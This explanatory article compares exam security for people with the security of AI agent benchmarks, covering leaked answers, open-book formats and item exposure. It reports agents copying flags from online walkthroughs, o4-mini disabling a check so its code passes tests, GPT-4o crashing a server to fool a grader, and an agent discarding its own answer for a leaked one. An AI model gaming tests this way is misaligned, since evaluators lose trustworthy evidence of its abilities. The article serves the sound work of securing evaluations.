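# Exam security for AI agents: preventing and detecting outside help during evaluations

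## How exams are secured and how AI agents are tested

Test security is the practice of preventing, detecting and responding to cheating in exams. Organizations that use exams to license nurses, admit students or recruit staff have long experience with it and with its failures, such as leaked papers, candidates copying from each other, answer sheets altered after time is up, and inattentive proctors. (Proctoring, or invigilation, means watching test-takers during a test, in person, by video or with software.) People who evaluate AI systems now face a similar problem. They set a system tasks to find out what it can do, and some systems have passed those tasks with help that the evaluators never meant to allow.

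An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that works through many steps using tools such as a command line, files or a web browser. Evaluators usually test agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare models. Older benchmarks left little room for cheating during the test. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gives the example of GLUE, which in 2019 tested whether a model could identify grammatical sentences. A model taking that test had no way to look up answers. An agent needs a command line to repair software or probe a server, but it may be able to use the same command line to fetch a published answer or edit a file that counts towards its score. *Background*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, attributes the difficulty to this flexibility, since an agent that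 can write and run code has many more ways to reach a solution nobody intended.

Cheating on such a test means improving a result in a way the evaluator did not intend to allow, regardless of the agent's intent.

### One run, from task text to score

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Security exercises make a good example because success is clearly defined. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent must obtain a hidden string, the flag, by breaking into a practice target. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four competitions for human hackers. The fastest human team took 2 minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest. One task, MOTP (short for "multiple one-time password"), hides its flag behind a login page.

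The run begins with the task text, which states the goal, gives the target server's address and lists some starter files. The model may already have had help by this point. If its training data included the task and a published solution, it may have memorized the answer.

The agent's starter files include a copy of the target's source code to study. This copy contains a dummy flag, while the real one is only on the server. This small security measure works as long as nobody leaves the real flag, or a worked solution, elsewhere within the agent's reach.

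The test runs inside a harness, the software that gives the agent its task and tools, runs it and collects its answer. The harness places the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. Cybench's sandbox is a container (a walled-off space that behaves like a small separate computer) with the usual tools of a security tester. The server the agent must attack runs in another container on the same network, so the agent needs some network access. The evaluator decides whether that access extends to the open internet. This matters because competitors and organisers often post write-ups of the challenges after a competition ends, and an agent with internet access could find them. If the sandbox also lets the agent exchange messages or files with other agents, it can get answers from them too.

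The agent then works in a loop. At each step, it reads its memory and produces a response that contains an action, such as a command. The harness executes the command and adds its output, called an observation, to the agent's memory before the next step. To solve MOTP without cheating, the agent has to notice that the source code exposes a username and password, and then find a programming error that lets a visitor past the one-time password.

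An AI agent receives a line of source code, a reply from the server and a web page with the full solution all in the same way, as observations. To find out whether the agent had outside help, an evaluator has to read the transcript, which records the agent's messages, its tool calls, their results and, where available, its written reasoning. Transcripts are long. The case study in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covered 6,390 of them, and many of those from OpenAI's o1 model were the equivalent of dozens of pages.

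The run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches its step limit. A grader, the program or model that decides whether a submission passes, compares the answer with the key and awards 1 or 0. Cybench's grader also awards the point if the flag appears in an observation. Both checks only compare strings, so a flag copied from a blog earns the same point as one obtained from the server.

Many other tasks have no flag. A coding task usually passes if the repaired software gets through a set of automatic tests. The agent may find a way to satisfy the tests without fixing the fault, or try to change the tests. Hamin and Edelman sort cheating into two kinds in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. Solution contamination is an agent's access, during the test, to answers or hints it was not meant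 to have. Grader gaming is getting a passing mark without doing the intended task.

Some help is legitimate. Cybench has a second mode in which the harness leads the agent towards the flag with a series of questions, such as which file contains the login details. Zhang and colleagues report these results separately from unguided ones. The same hint, taken from a web page during an unguided run, would spoil the result. Help is improper when the evaluator did not intend the agent to have it, and evaluators differ on what help to allow once an agent has tools.

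Evaluators summarise a set of runs with two figures. The pass rate is the share of tasks passed by any means, and the solve rate is the share passed without detected cheating. Evaluators often run each task several times because a model's output varies between attempts, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains. The guide also points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together. School exams have no close parallel to this, because the examiner does not supply the means by which a candidate acts.

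### Before the test and during it

The most familiar worry about AI benchmarks is training-data contamination, in which the model learned from text that contained the test questions or their answers. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* distinguishes this from solution contamination, in which an agent looks up a solution during the test. It adds that this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model and so could not have been in its training data.

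For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues chose tasks from competitions held between 2022 and 2024 to limit overlap with training data. Nearly half of the tasks were released after the training cutoff of almost every model they tested. This was a sensible precaution against memorised answers, but a temporary one, since later models train on later text. It also did not address write-ups that an agent could find online during a run.

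When an agent looks up an answer during a test, the transcript normally shows the command it ran and the result. Evaluators can detect this by reading the transcript carefully, or prevent it by running the test on a closed network. If the agent has memorised the answer, the transcript may show no sign of it except a solution that arrives suspiciously early. Evaluators can address this by using fresh questions.

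### What depends on the score

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. The standard reference is *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. In this tradition, validity is a property of a conclusion, not of the test itself. If an agent passes MOTP by copying the flag from a write-up, the pass is decent evidence that the agent can find things on the internet, but no evidence that it can break into a server. Breaking into a server is the construct, meaning the ability the test is meant to measure.

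Developers use such scores when deciding whether a model is ready for release. Safety policies at the large AI companies set capability thresholds, for instance in cyberattack, above which a model needs stronger safeguards. Customers and researchers also use scores to compare models. Cheating distorts these comparisons because, as NIST observes, loopholes in effect penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely.

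When an evaluation is used to decide whether a model crosses a safety threshold, errors in both directions matter. A driving examiner worries mainly about passing someone who cannot drive. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities can overstate the danger by counting copied flags as break-ins, or understate it by using a sandbox that blocks methods the agent would have in real life. Understating it is arguably worse, because a developer may then release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. University assessment involves the same trade-off. In *Validity matters more than cheating*, Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) treat cheating as one threat to validity among several and warn that measures against it can also do harm, for example when an anti-cheating technology creates problems for inclusion.

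### Prevention, deterrence, detection and response

The International Test Commission issued guidelines on test security in 2014. Their categories of threat informed the *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* (2022), which the Commission produced with the Association of Test Publishers. The later document distinguishes a threat, such as the possibility that someone could photograph the questions, from a breach, which requires evidence that someone did. Risk is the likelihood of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, and a test's owner should spend most on the highest risks.

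Prevention makes it harder for a threat to become a breach. One method is to lower item exposure, which is how often a test question has been seen, so that candidates are less likely to know the question in advance. Adaptive tests do this by giving different candidates different questions. Another method is to shuffle the answer options, so that a crib sheet reading "1C, 2A, 3D" is useless.

Deterrence means persuading candidates not to cheat. The exam owner explains the rules, has candidates sign them, and makes it clear that cheaters will probably be caught and punished.

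Detection covers proctors, tip lines, web searches for stolen questions, and "data forensics", the statistical search for odd patterns in results. The exam owner then responds by investigating, acting on the finding, and hearing any appeal. The 2022 guidelines group detection and response together because one achieves little without the other.

Each of these has some equivalent in agent testing, and NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes CAISI's versions. For prevention, CAISI runs its coding evaluations offline and lets agents in security tasks reach only software packages and a list of approved sites. For detection, it uses AI tools to search transcripts, and people check what the tools flag. The suggested response is to discard the affected runs or mark them as failures. For deterrence, an earlier CAISI prompt warned the agent that its actions would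 be monitored and that looking up exploits would make it "fail the interview". A human candidate who ignored such a warning would risk a career, but it is much less clear what an agent has to lose. A stated rule can still help by removing ambiguity about what the evaluator wants.

Under the guidelines, a testing organisation should also have a written security plan, updated at least once a year, that lists the threats and names the people responsible for each measure. It should keep a log of incidents, prepare a response plan in advance, and budget for investigations. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Test Security for Large Scale Educational, Credentialing, and Workplace Testing* (2019) makes similar recommendations and gives the main responsibility to the test's sponsor and its contractors. It also warns of conflicts of interest, such as teachers scoring their own students,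 and a company that grades its own model has much the same conflict.

It is often hard to say who owns an AI benchmark, because one group writes the tasks and anyone may then run them under conditions of their own choosing. CAISI discovered that it had been giving agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, while other evaluators had not. According to NIST, CAISI learned this from the others' published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a preferred set-up. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces a draft guide to benchmark practice, says that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI evaluations have no proctors, identity checks or appeals, and should have them.

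### Honest test-takers and secure tests

In *Defending Assessment Security in a Digital World* (2021), Phillip Dawson, who studies assessment at Deakin University, distinguishes academic integrity from assessment security, a distinction that is useful well beyond universities. Academic integrity promotes values, using teaching and institutional culture to make people honest, while assessment security puts obstacles in the way of cheating. Teaching slides from the University of Queensland quote Dawson's definition of assessment security, from before the book came out, as "measures taken to harden assessment against attempts to cheat", which includes detecting attempts and producing evidence of them. A summary by the University of Hong Kong (HKU) calls integrity positive and educative, and security adversarial and punitive.

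People confuse integrity with exam security because both reduce cheating. A student who behaves only for fear of being caught still produces a sound exam result. But as Dawson and colleagues point out, that student has not shown integrity, because good behaviour may just have been the rational choice.

The same distinction applies to agents. Training a model to respect the spirit of its instructions is integrity work, while sealing the sandbox, protecting the grader and searching the transcript are security. If an agent copied nothing because the network was off, its score is free of that kind of help, but the evaluator hasn't learned how it would behave with the network on. NIST reasons similarly when it sets aside what a model understood or intended. Only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement. A model's readiness to break the spirit of an instruction is a separate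 issue, which becomes important when people rely on the model for real work.

Four traditional exam threats, with their closest counterparts in an agent's run, are these:

| Exam threat | Agent counterpart | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked paper | Test tasks or solutions in the model's training data | Before the run, in the model itself |
| Smuggled notes | Write-ups found online, or solution files left in the sandbox | During the run, through tool results |
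| Accomplice | Another agent that passes on answers or hints | During the run, through messages or shared files |
| Altered answer sheet | Changes to the tests or scoring files, or a submission that satisfies the grader without doing the task | At the grader |

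## What counts as cheating when tools are allowed

Any lookup is cheating in a closed-book exam, but an AI agent is supposed to run commands and read the output, so the evaluator has to distinguish lookups that are part of the task from those that defeat its purpose. Three organisations that regularly test advanced models have written definitions of cheating, and their definitions differ.

### Three working definitions

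*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or doing something "explicitly disallowed by the rules", to reach a goal by a shortcut that the task was not meant to permit, or should not permit. This definition suits AISI's security tasks, which each have a defined scope and a set of rules. Calling an act cheating in this sense does not imply that the agent meant to deceive. When AISI asked models about acts it had classed as cheating, they often described the acts as allowed, and AISI thinks misunderstanding may explain some of those answers.

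In a 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the non-profit METR defined cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task disallows, "rather than solving the task within the expected evaluation constraints". METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) used the term "reward hacking" for much the same behaviour, describing models that modified the scoring code or obtained the reference answer. That term comes from the study of training, where a model learns whatever earns reward, including things its developers never wanted. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "task gaming" for shortcuts on a task set in words, because nobody can diagnose reward hacking without knowing how the model was trained.

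Hamin and Edelman of CAISI say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, and so solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". By this definition, a model can cheat even if the evaluator stated no rules.

### CAISI's examples from 2025

CAISI applied its definition to transcripts it already had and published the results in late 2025. The models are now old, with OpenAI's GPT-5 among the newest. Hamin and Edelman sorted the cases into solution contamination (obtaining answers) and grader gaming (fooling the automatic check).

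On Cybench, agents found walkthroughs online and sometimes copied the flag from them. NIST reports three such instances for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for any other model. SWE-bench Verified uses software faults that the maintainers have since fixed. CAISI had left the internet on so that agents could install the packages they needed, and on two of 498 tasks, o3 used that access to read a newer version of the library it was repairing that already contained the fix. Leaks can also happen without the internet. CAISI found that agents had got one Cybench flag from a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident.

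The model that gamed the grader on SWE-bench Verified was o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. On five tasks, its code passed the tests but clearly would not have worked as a repair. In one of them, the bug was that a built-in check failed under certain conditions, and o4-mini disabled the check.

Grader gaming was most common on CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, where the agent must exploit a particular known flaw in a server's software. The agent proves success by causing a specified effect, such as making the server unresponsive. Several models caused the effect without using the flaw. GPT-4o, for instance, overwhelmed one server with data until it stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success.

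Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of runs on CVE-Bench and 0.3% on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, they did so by using newer code in 0.1% of runs and by gaming tests in 0.2%. CAISI calls these figures lower bounds because its search may have missed cases. They are also a poor guide to current models. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) measured overall cheating rates from 11% to 78% across nine newer agents. These rates are only loosely comparable with CAISI's, because *CheatBench* planted an opportunity to cheat in most of its test environments and counted failed attempts as well as successes.

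### Where the definitions disagree

Two cases from CAISI's own prompts show where the definitions differ. For Cybench, CAISI failed to tell agents that they could not look up flags or walkthroughs. Its CVE-Bench prompt was too strict. It restricted agents to the information, files and machines they had been given, which ruled out downloading the target software's source code. NIST explains that CAISI considered this download reasonable because human vulnerability researchers often do the same. The table applies each organisation's wording to both cases.

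| Definition | Agent reads a Cybench walkthrough, with no rule against it | Agent downloads source code, against a stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cheating, because the flag no longer shows skill at breaking in | Legitimate, because researchers work this way |
| METR | Unclear: no bug and no broken rule, but perhaps outside the "expected" constraints | Cheating, because the task disallows it |
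| AISI | Cheating, if walkthroughs are outside the task's scope | Unclear: a broken rule, but hardly a shortcut |

In practice, AISI lists searching the internet for solutions among the common kinds of cheating it sees, so the three would probably soon agree on the Cybench case. Their main disagreement is about the source code.

Much of the disagreement over what counts as cheating comes from measuring two things at once. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) criticises treating "success" as a single quality, when whether an agent handled the task and whether it respected the policy are separate questions. An agent that downloads forbidden source code and then exploits the flaw has shown both that it can exploit flaws and that it will break a rule. Someone estimating how dangerous the agent's hacking is can still count the result as a pass, but someone deciding whether to trust the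 agent with a company's passwords should care more about the broken rule.

Defining cheating by stated rules is practical because an outsider can check a transcript against a list, while the evaluator's intent may be unwritten. But universities have had trouble with such lists. Dawson and colleagues note that lists of banned acts need constant additions as technology changes, and that scholars barely agree on what to include. Some count reading a condensed study guide instead of the set text as cheating. With enough mild items on the list, a survey can produce a cheating rate above 90% among students. An agent's cheating rate has the same weakness if it depends on how much the evaluator happened to forbid.

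### Validity and wrongdoing

Dawson and colleagues would rather ask what an assessor can still conclude from the work. With X for the ability in question, the argument runs like this:

1. A score is evidence that the test-taker has ability X.
2. In this case, help did the work that X was supposed to do.
3. So this score is not evidence of X.

An evaluator can withhold credit for the parts of a task that an agent had help with, without deciding whether anyone did wrong. Dawson and colleagues quote the testing researchers Cizek and Wollack, who wrote in 2017 that people may disagree about the ethics of cheating but cannot dispute that it threatens the meaning of a score. If a student gets help with part of a task, giving no credit for that part is "simply assessment, not punishment", because the assessor does not know whether the student can do it.

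Dawson and colleagues' case against dwelling on the wrongness of cheating applies less well to AI benchmarks. One common complaint is that cheats gain an unfair advantage. Dawson and colleagues report the reply that this treats education as a race, whereas under fixed standards one student's unearned grade should not affect anyone else's. AI benchmarks very often are a race, because developers publish rankings and a model that copies answers moves ahead of one that does not.

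Premise 1 fails when nobody has decided what X is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) first requires a valid capability test to have a clearly specified target, clear conditions for success, and an environment that is fair on a common-sense reading of the task. A coding benchmark could test whether an agent can diagnose faults, or whether it can get them fixed by any means a developer has. An agent that copies the repair from a newer version of the library has fixed the fault without showing that it can diagnose one.

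Premise 2 is harder to settle, because help comes in degrees. Anthropic's Opus 4 looked at later changes to some of the code it was repairing, but CAISI found no case in which it viewed the official fix for the bug it was working on. What it saw may have replaced a little of the skill being tested, or none. The transcript can't settle which, because it shows only what the agent read, not how well it would have done otherwise.

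An agent that copies a flag may still be able to break into the server, but the run gives no evidence that it can. This uncertainty matters when evaluators score the run. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, changed more than twentyfold depending on whether cheating attempts counted as failures or successes.

One objection to penalizing agents for searching the web is that working professionals do it all day. NIST responds by comparing the run with the real setting that the test imitates. A developer with a new bug can read documentation and old discussions, but can't look up how someone later fixed that bug. A Cybench walkthrough exists only because the puzzle is old, and an agent that depends on walkthroughs will get stuck on a server nobody has written about. This is a concern about external validity, which NIST describes as whether results will hold outside the study.

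That answer is convincing for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but less so for CVE-Bench, where the flaws are public knowledge. A criminal exploiting one of them would probably start by looking for published attack code. Banning that code makes sense if the evaluator wants to know whether an agent can write an attack itself. But if the aim is to estimate how much damage someone could do with the agent's help, the ban may make the agent look safer than it is. In its guidance, CAISI accepts that full internet access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure the ceiling of a model's abilities.

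### Hard cases

An agent can usually look up general techniques, but not a write-up of the task it is being tested on. A workable test is whether the page would be just as useful for a new task of the same type. A page containing the task's flag fails this test, while software documentation and "cheat sheets" for a programming language pass, and CAISI counted both of these as legitimate.

CAISI also accepted the use of FactorDB, a public database of numbers that people have already factored, in cryptography tasks. The agent looks up the factors directly, but factoring is only a step towards the flag, and the skill is in working out what to factor and why. In one CheatBench task, the agent must factor a large number in a timed job interview that forbids code. Factoring is the whole test there, and Phan and colleagues count even writing a program to do it as cheating. They treat mathematical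 proofs in the same way. An agent may consult an existing proof if the user just wants a result proved, but not if the user has asked for independent work.

Flag guessing is a different problem because it involves no outside help. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench records tried at some point to guess a flag from clues in the task text, and some did so in most of their attempts. None ever guessed right. NIST classifies this as unsuccessful cheating, which seems harsh, since candidates in multiple-choice exams guess all the time. A wrong guess would not qualify as cheating under CAISI's own definition, which requires the model to have solved the task. Whether or not guessing counts as cheating, a lucky guess would earn a full point without any break-in, and that point would be no more valid than one earned by copying the flag. The sensible remedy is to make flags too random to guess.

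Whether calling a second model is legitimate depends on whose ability the score is supposed to describe. Some harnesses supply helper models, in which case the score describes the whole system. In CheatBench's board games, an agent plays chess or Go against another model and can find a way to consult a game engine, a specialist program for choosing moves. Phan and colleagues count that as cheating because the agent is supposed to choose its own moves.

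The agent needs to be able to tell what counts as cheating. An earlier version of the chess task, by Dean Valentine, told agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". An agent might reasonably take that as permission to use an algorithm of its own. Phan and colleagues changed the sentence so that agents had to demonstrate their chess ability with other players, and cheating fell sharply.

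The agents that crashed the CVE-Bench servers broke no stated rule. CAISI had asked them to cause an effect on the server but had not said they must use the named flaw. A student in that position would have strong grounds for appeal. CAISI was still right to count these runs as cheating in its own sense of the word, because flooding a server with junk takes little skill and the benchmark was meant to measure something harder. The fault lay in the test, and Dawson and colleagues similarly place the problem in the assessment, not the student, when students use AI in assessments that can't prevent it. CAISI has since added a rule that any route other than the named flaw will count as a failure.

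Researchers disagree about how explicit the rules should be. NIST recommends stating all the rules that the evaluator means to enforce, and no others. Phan and colleagues deliberately leave many expectations unstated. They argue that an interviewer can expect independent work without listing every prohibited act, and that an explicit ban alerts the agent that someone may be checking for that act. NIST's approach is better for measuring skill, where confusion about the rules only adds noise. To learn how an agent behaves when nobody has thought to forbid something, the evaluator has to leave some prohibitions unstated.

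### Open-book exams

Examiners can also allow outside help, as in an open-book exam, where candidates may consult reference material ranging from one approved source to the whole internet. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies doctors, studied the format because doctors had asked for it. They look things up when they treat patients and wanted the exam to reflect that (ABIM, 2017).

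Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, randomly assigned 825 physicians to take the same exam with a closed or open book and with normal or extra time. The open-book groups could use UpToDate, an online medical reference. The questions separated strong doctors from weak ones slightly better with the reference than without it (average discrimination, the usual measure of this, was 0.39 versus 0.34), which suggests that looking things up did not replace medical knowledge. The exam also appeared to measure the same single ability either way. Physicians took 110 seconds per question with the reference and 79 without it. The trial covered only one reference work, and three of the paper's four authors worked for ABIM.

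In 2020, because of the pandemic, Imperial College London's medical school let second-year students take an exam remotely with free use of the internet, although it had been written for closed-book conditions. Davies, McLean and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, compared the results with the previous year's closed-book exam. The average mark rose from 72.1% to 85.7%. Marks on questions that tested factual recall rose most, from 73.0% to 88.7%, but marks on questions that tested understanding or application rose almost as much, from 70.4% to 84.4%. The two exams shared only 16 of 128 questions, and nobody supervised the 2020 exam, so other causes, including collusion, may explain part of the rise. When the school gave an open-book exam to final-year students, whose course concentrates on clinical reasoning, the median mark was the same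 as the year before.

The most likely explanation is how much of the exam can be answered by looking things up. A doctor can find facts in a medical reference but still has to work out which of them matter for the patient in the question. A second-year student who is asked to recall a fact can often just search for it.

ABIM now runs an open-book online assessment for doctors, which still needs a good deal of security. Its code of conduct lets participants use written resources as they would in daily practice but keeps the questions confidential. MDedge's *Using ABIM's Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment* summarizes the rule for doctors as any resource except another physician. ABIM also warns participants not to show a question to a colleague or enter a whole question into an AI tool. It has suspended a small number of people for breaking its policies and, in the most serious cases, barred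 them from the assessment. Doctors may read about a disease but not have the question answered for them, a rule much like CAISI's distinction between documentation and walkthroughs.

With internet access, Cybench was like an open-book exam whose book contained the answer key. CAISI's later setup for security tasks, which allowed package downloads and access to a list of approved sites, is closer to giving every doctor the same reference work. Permitting help is better when the agent will have that help in real use and the help does not include the answers. It is also better than a ban that the evaluator can't enforce. Dawson and colleagues warn that such a ban damages validity because assessors then judge the results as if everyone had obeyed it.

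Evaluators of agents can't copy exams for people exactly, however. In open-book exams, time limits help limit how much people look up. ABIM's doctors needed an extra half-minute per question when they had the reference, and Imperial's students had only about a minute per question in all, so nobody could look up everything. An agent can read a long page in seconds. Banning reference material also achieves less with a language model, which may have memorised the walkthrough in training.

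## Leaked questions and answers

Testing organisations measure item exposure by the exposure rate, the share of candidates who receive a given question. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* (1993), a report from the US Educational Testing Service (ETS), explains that organisations usually limit exposure in paper exams by restricting how often they reuse a version of the test and how often a candidate may retake the test. Those rules are much less effective for an exam that runs on computers almost every day from one stock of questions, as ETS discovered in 1994.

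### The 1994 GRE case

ETS runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American graduate schools use to select applicants. In November 1993 it introduced an adaptive computer version, in which software picks each question from a pool based on the candidate's previous answers. The paper exam was held four times a year, with different questions each time. Kaplan, an exam coaching company, sent about 20 employees to take the computer version once each and remember what they could. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), together they remembered 70% to 80% of the questions, although Kaplan's GRE director had not told anyone to concentrate on a particular part.

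FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, an advocacy group's account based on court documents, helps explain why this was so easy. ETS used one pool of questions from November 1993 to September 1994 and a second for the next three months, while telling the New York State Senate that it used many pools at once. A year before the launch, two of its test developers had warned that groups of candidates might memorise parts of the pool and combine them.

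ETS suspended the computer exam for a week and promised to show each question to a smaller share of candidates. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) describes ETS's plans for more question pools, hundreds of extra questions and more shuffling. ETS also sued Kaplan, which agreed to pay $150,000 and to stop memorising and reproducing ETS questions (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

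Kaplan had a financial reason to embarrass ETS. The ETS president, Nancy Cole, pointed out that coaching firms made more money from infrequent paper exams because they could teach large classes a few times a year. The episode showed that the questions were easy to steal, but it didn't show that anyone had benefited from the theft. Kaplan kept the questions to itself, and Cole said there was no evidence that anyone's result was wrong. In the lawsuit, however, she conceded that one or two people with good memories could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage.

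The evidence of harm was better in 2002, after GRE answers appeared on the internet. ETS compared score changes in 40 countries, found a significant rise in only a few, and went back to the paper exam in four of them. CBS News put the number of students affected at more than 55,000 a year.

### Capping how often a question appears

Adaptive tests are particularly prone to overexposing questions because the software tends to pick the ones that reveal most about a candidate's ability. Barrada, Veldkamp and Olea explain in *Multiple Maximum Exposure Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing* that a few questions then go to a large share of candidates, while many others in the pool rarely appear.

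The most popular remedy is a rule that Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985, which separates selecting a question from administering it. Let P(S) be the share of candidates for whom the software selects a question, and let r be the highest exposure rate the organisation will accept. Whenever the software selects the question, it administers it with probability

min(1, r / P(S))

and otherwise moves on to another question. For a question with P(S) above r, the exposure rate becomes P(S) × r / P(S), which is r. Suppose the software selects a question for 60% of candidates and the cap is 20%. Since 0.20 / 0.60 is one third, the software administers the question one time in three, and only 20% of candidates see it.

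No cap can go below the average exposure rate, which is the number of questions in a test divided by the number in the pool. If each candidate answers 25 questions from a pool of 500, the average question reaches 5% of candidates, and the only way to lower that figure is to write more questions or ask fewer. Capping also reduces precision somewhat, because the software often has to skip the most informative question.

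The rule takes a long time to set up, because withholding popular questions makes the software select others more often, which changes their P(S). Newer methods adjust the probabilities automatically as candidates take the test, and *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing* (van der Linden and Choi) describes refinements to one of them. *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing* (Barrada, Abad and Veldkamp, 2009) found the Sympson-Hetter rule the worst of three methods at keeping questions under the cap, although all three measured ability about equally well.

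A cap works much better against one candidate tipping off a friend than against an organised group. With a 20% cap, the friend will have seen any given question at most one time in five. But if 20 people take the test independently and pool what they remember, the chance that at least one of them saw a question at the cap is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. With a 5% cap, it would still be 64%. Before the Kaplan episode, an ETS test designer had written that no amount of exposure control could rule out an organised group memorising and sharing questions.

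Public AI benchmarks usually have no exposure control. Every model gets every task, so the exposure rate is 100%, and the tasks are often online with their answers. Very large question pools would help less with AI agents than with people. In a 1994 comment recorded by Elon University, Katzman suggested that the GRE draw on some 10,000 questions, including ones already public, because nobody could memorise enough of them to benefit. An agent with a search tool doesn't need to memorise any, because it can look up one question in 10,000 about as easily as one in 100.

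### Search agents that find the test

CAISI's agents found Cybench walkthroughs that people had written for other readers. Search agents can also find the benchmark itself. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI study, calls this search-time contamination, meaning that search results contain clues to an answer because they derive from the test. It is a form of solution contamination.

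Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions written by experts), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They logged each agent's sources and flagged any question for which the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The agents retrieved copies with correct answers attached for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 2% to 4% of those in GPQA and about 1% of those in SimpleQA. In one log, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in the dataset and submitted that instead.

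On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents did better on the flagged questions than on the rest, by more than 20 percentage points in one case. The flagged questions might have been easier, so to test whether copying helped, Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If those are percentage points, the leak added roughly half a point to the overall score. That is small, but differences between leading models can also be small. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 led the smaller o4-mini by only 2.2 points on the exam.

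The 3% figure is not a general rate of leakage. In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The check also looked only for certain web addresses, so it would have missed a copy on a blog. When Han and colleagues limited the Perplexity agents to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. This suggests that later pages, perhaps including copies and discussions of the questions, had helped the agents.

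Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, extended the search for leaks beyond Hugging Face. They studied medical questions, which circulate widely on forums and revision sites. Most of their experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and reasoning are fully visible. They tested it on six benchmarks and sorted the leaks into three levels.

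| Level | What the search returns | How Wang and colleagues detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | A link that gives away the benchmark's name or a question's identifier | Patterns in web addresses |
| Question-context leakage | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | Long stretches of text shared with the question |
| Explicit answer leakage | The question together with its answer | A language model that judged each page |

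On one benchmark where people independently labelled the leaks, the language model's flags were all correct, but it missed about one in six explicit answers.

Older benchmarks leaked the most. The agent retrieved explicit answers for almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, but for only about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA, the agent's working answer was correct 19% of the time just before it retrieved an explicit answer and 79% of the time just after. Wang and colleagues explain that the retrieved copies of questions sometimes listed the answer options in a different order, which could mislead the agent for a turn or two.

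The weaker kinds of leak did not reliably help. On MedMCQA, the agent got 84% of questions right when it found only metadata, compared with 90% when it found no leak. This may be because the agent searches longer on hard questions and so has more chances to come across the benchmark. Comparing leaked questions with clean ones can overstate or understate the effect of a leak, so the blocking experiment in the Scale AI study is more convincing.

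The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' main estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%. The estimate comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam and matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions with no sign of a leak (20.8%). But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the questions, which could add at most two points. The rest of the gap may be due to weaker leaks, or to differences in difficulty that the calculation ignores.

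### How much a leak adds to a score

Suppose an agent can solve a share p of the tasks unaided and can retrieve the answers to a share L. If leaks are equally common among easy and hard tasks, and the agent uses every answer it finds, its observed pass rate is

p + L × (1 − p)

because a leak changes the outcome only on tasks that the agent would otherwise have failed. With a true solve rate of 30% and answers available for 20% of tasks, this gives 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.44. The evaluator would report 44% for an agent that can solve 30%, and would rank it above a more capable agent that solves 40% and looks nothing up.

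How much the leak inflates the pass rate depends on which tasks leaked. The rate stays at 30% if the agent could already solve all of them and rises to 50% if it could solve none. An evaluator who knows only how many answers leaked can therefore give a range but not a corrected score.

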